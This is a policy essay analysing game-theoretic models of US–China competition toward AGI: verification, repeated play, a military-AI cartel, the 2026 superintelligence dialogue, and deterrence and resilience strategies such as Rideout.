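Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect, because the dangers are so large. Their payoffs imply that a state need be only about 11% sure that its rival is holding back. But another example in the same paper implies a much stricter standard. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build the system, because a 10% chance of disaster is better than a 20% chance. It would hold back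 only if it was more than 90% sure that China would not go ahead. The standards differ because racing is worth almost nothing in the payoff table, even to the winner, while in the example it has a 90% chance of going well. A government may therefore demand more inspection the more it trusts its own engineers to keep control.

Restraint can also be easier when countries choose repeatedly. Abraham and colleagues extend their model so that the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each can then threaten to race in every later round if the other cheats by racing even once. Suppose c is 10 and R is 20, which would be a prisoner's dilemma if they chose only once. Each round without AGI is worth 3 to each country if both are careful, 2 if both race, and 4 to one that races alone. With these invented numbers, the threat keeps both countries careful as long as the chance of AGI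 arriving in each round is below 50%. Above that, too little time is left for the punishment to deter cheating. An agreement that held for years could therefore collapse when AGI seemed close, even if nobody's intentions had changed. The threat also works only if each side can detect cheating.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is more pessimistic about repeated play. It also starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium the two countries sabotage each other. Adding wonder weapons, repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. The players seem to have options more harmful than speeding up research, which may explain why repeated play hurts in this model when it helps in the other.

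Root finds cooperation possible only when he adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse, proliferation and AI that does not do what its makers intended. In the RAND model, for example, if c began at 10 and rose by 2 a year while R stayed at 20, the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma after five years. But R might rise too as AGI came closer, and governments would probably not be persuaded by the accumulated danger until some of the harm had happened. The states would also have spent those five years racing, which would make it harder for them to trust each other.

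### Why verification is hard

Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that they learn secrets their own country could use in a war. Katzke and Futerman take this trade-off from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who used it to explain why arms control is rare. In a chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" where the trade-off is especially bad. Civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart, so inspectors would need to look closely. AI is also spreading throughout the economy and the armed forces, so a close look would reveal a great deal.

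Vaynman and Volpe reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency because inspections could expose both commercial secrets and military weaknesses. To check what an advanced AI model was for, inspectors might need to examine its algorithms, its training data and the ways people used it. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job because they can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about a country's aircraft or tanks.

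They also expect AI to make ordinary weapons harder to recognise. A warship without a crew needs no living quarters, so a cargo ship with AI navigation and hidden missile launchers could look like any other cargo ship. A drone network that monitors crops could be adapted to find troops.

*The Manhattan Trap* accepts that controlling AI in general would probably fail, but argues that superintelligence is an exception. A project to build it would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and the economy would not depend on the project until it succeeded. States could protect military secrets by keeping superintelligence training separate from the computers that run their armed forces' AI. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could supplement satellite monitoring.

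Katzke and Futerman concede that the task would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips. A more immediate difficulty is that the companies closest to AGI train general-purpose models and sell them to the public, so a superintelligence project might look like ordinary business. States could instead cap the total computing power anyone could use for training, whatever the purpose. Inspectors would have less need to judge what a project was for, but the cap would also hold back useful products.

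### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe would try to keep military AI recognisable rather than control AI itself. They propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel to set common rules for AI in weapons. Military systems might carry a digital watermark, run on special chips or separate networks, and record their reasoning in a form that people can check. Members would audit one another and supply advanced military AI only to other countries that follow the rules.

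Political choices have made weapons easier to tell apart from similar technologies in the past. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they were putting the missiles in hardened underground silos and keeping large liquid-fuelled space rockets above ground. They did this to protect the missiles and to lift heavier satellites, but it also made the two kinds of rocket easy to distinguish.

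Companies might join for commercial reasons. Buyers pay more for certified wood, so timber companies accept the Forest Stewardship Council's rules. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year. In the Kimberley Process, which certifies diamonds, governments provide customs checks that companies could not organise themselves. Governments are also large customers for AI, and could refuse to buy from companies that did not join.

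Watermarks are of limited use against cheating, however, because a state that wanted to hide a weapon would leave the watermark off, making the weapon look civilian. To find it, inspectors would have to examine unmarked systems, which brings back the original problem. Vaynman and Volpe answer that early rules make later cheating harder, as they did for Iran, whose nuclear work was harder to hide because it had already accepted inspections. Early rules would help against a state that had to change many existing systems, but less against a small new programme.

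The cartel also needs conditions that the transition period may not provide. Vaynman and Volpe say it can work only if being first to AGI does not let a state eliminate its adversaries, cheating brings only small or short-lived advantages, and the rules do not expose valuable company secrets. They think these conditions could hold because they expect the leading countries to reach each milestone at about the same time. If they are wrong, the cartel would fail when governments most needed it. Even a successful cartel would do little to slow the race to AGI, though it might make the resulting weapons easier to limit.

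### Where official contact stands

The United States and China have begun to follow up their leaders' agreement in May 2026 to talk about AI. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that on 25 September, after another summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The United States said both sides had agreed to the term, and Beijing said it valued Washington's use of it. But the Chinese statement of 26 September, covered in The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November and had not taken place as of early October.

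How much talks can achieve depends on which game the two governments think they are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each will race whatever the other says, but in a trust dilemma, talking could help both settle on restraint. Even then, a state that secretly planned to race would want its rival to hold back. In the second column of the table, a racing country gets 50 if its rival is careful and only 30 if the rival is not. The state would therefore make the same promises as an honest one.

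The incident channel may be useful sooner. It doesn't require either side to slow down, and a government that had lost control of an AI system would have a strong reason to tell the other side that it was not attacking. If the two sides used the channel for small incidents first, each could check the other's accounts against its own evidence before having to rely on them in a crisis.

Officials could also prepare for agreements they do not yet want. IFP, an American think tank, recommends creating "option value" for international cooperation on the risks of automated AI research. This could mean developing ways now to inspect data centres or compare dangerous test results, so that leaders who suddenly wanted a deal would not have to wait years for the tools. There is reason to hurry, because in the repeated game restraint is easiest to sustain while AGI still seems distant.

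### Three ways to avert an attack

Other proposals try to prevent war without slowing the race. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) calls for a global security architecture that keeps competitors stable enough to prepare for advanced AI. Karl Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues covers one part of that task, preventing attacks on AI programmes. Mueller points out that fear of a rival's AI leads to war only if a government also decides that using force is a good idea. China might not want to attack if it expected to copy American AI and use it better. Mueller describes three ways to dissuade governments that do consider an attack.

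Protection makes an attack less likely to succeed. A state can defend its data centres, hide them, strengthen them or build spares, including in allied countries. This works even if the attacker doesn't believe any threat or promise, because the defences are already there. But the defender has to pay for them in advance, and the attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Protection is also less of a deterrent when the attacker loses little by failing. If a successful cyberattack is worth 100 times what a rival loses by making each attempt, the rival will keep trying unless the chance of success falls below 1%.

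Mueller puts preemptive attacks on a rival's weapons in the same category. Such attacks would protect AI facilities only by starting the kind of conflict that the defences were meant to prevent.

Threatening retaliation gives a rival more to lose by attacking. The United States and China already have powerful armed forces, so they might find threats cheaper than defending every laboratory and power line. Threatening equal damage may not be enough, because a country that was losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI programme to destroy a better one. Threatening greater damage is less believable when the attack is minor. The victim also has to know who was responsible. If it could identify the attacker half the time, and dared to retaliate in half of those cases, a threatened loss of 100 would become an expected loss of only 25. Threats are therefore most useful against missile strikes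 and least useful against covert sabotage, which is the more likely danger.

Reassurance makes peace more attractive. Mueller compares a country facing decisive defeat in the AI race with Japan in 1941. The United States might offer joint research, shared technology or more openness about its plans. Rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well, since a one-time reward gives no reason to keep the peace afterwards. This approach depends on a rival trusting friendly actions despite years of hostility, and Mueller thinks it may be more promising with other countries than with China. Sharing technology could also help a rival catch up or find weak points to attack.

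These approaches can interfere with one another. A state cannot make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them vulnerable to reassure its rival. It could also use the forces that let it punish an attack to start one. Mueller therefore favours measures that help with one aim without doing much harm to the others, such as removing obvious weak points and getting better at identifying attackers.

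He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military power to a nervous rival. This requires no sacrifice, but companies that want investment have a strong incentive to exaggerate it, and governments have limited influence over what people believe about AGI. The American name for the September dialogue suggests that Washington isn't trying very hard to lower expectations.

### Surviving the race without winning it

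Mueller and David Frelinger develop the case for protection into a broader policy, which they call AGI Rideout. The name resembles a Cold War term for nuclear forces that could survive, or "ride out", a first strike. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. The policy is not meant to win the race or slow it down. If the country could withstand an attack and cope with whatever its rival invented, both sides would have less to gain from striking early, and American leaders would have more options however the technology developed.

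Rideout relies on defenders adapting quickly enough. They probably could if AI improved drones and sensors over several years. If a rival suddenly gained a way to disable a defender's nuclear forces, spare data centres would help little, and there might be no time to build a countermeasure. The strategy is a good precaution against many kinds of AGI, but it still depends on nuclear deterrence in the worst case.

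Companies might also resist paying for defences against an attack that may never come, because spare equipment and tighter security make them less efficient. RAND suggests that resilience could give companies a competitive advantage if damaging AI incidents grew more common.

Mazarr also puts resilience at the centre of his strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. Besides the mutual promise not to attack AI programmes, he wants better intelligence about rivals' AI, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and protection for society as a whole, including power grids, computer networks and plans for carrying on when systems fail. Better intelligence should make a surprise less likely, and steady investment should reduce each side's fear of falling hopelessly behind. Resilience should make both sides more confident that they could survive an attack and still retaliate.

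Mazarr thinks the most likely danger is a series of separate emergencies, such as a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen or a model that causes harm by itself. He thinks stronger hospitals and computer systems would help in those emergencies, whatever their cause, while threats against another country's data centres would not.

Mazarr's strategy relies on AI arriving gradually and unevenly. A sudden intelligence explosion would strain the promise not to attack, though he believes resilience would absorb some of the shock. A second weakness is that both countries would keep investing to avoid falling behind. In the RAND model, that could easily amount to both racing, with the shared danger that racing brings. Resilience might reduce the harm, but it would offer little protection against a superintelligence that nobody could control.

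### When protection looks like preparation

A rival could see these measures, like any defence of data centres, as a bid for dominance. Kreps and colleagues include Mueller's argument that most such measures add little offensive power, so they should not make others feel much less secure. A wall or a backup generator does add little offensive power. But a rival that expects to lose the race may see its ability to disrupt the leader's programme as its last protection, and a wall could take that away.

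Suppose stopping the leader's AI programme is worth 100 to the follower, and an attack would bring retaliation that causes it 50 in harm. Today an attack has an 80% chance of success, so its expected value is 30. In a year, new defences will cut the chance to 20% and the expected value to −30. The follower therefore has to decide within months, when it could otherwise have waited to see whether the programme became dangerous. It would still hold back if it expected more than 80 in harm from retaliation.

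Timing makes a great difference. If the leader had begun years earlier, the follower would have valued stopping the programme at only 50. An attack would then have been worth 40, before accounting for retaliation, and the follower would have had no reason to rush.

Some defences are also riskier than others. Missile defences around data centres would be particularly worrying to a rival if it thought they could also weaken its nuclear deterrent. Rideout would require special care because some countermeasures to a rival's new weapons could be used as part of an attack. Better ways of tracing cyberattacks carry much less of this risk, and they could also clear an innocent rival.
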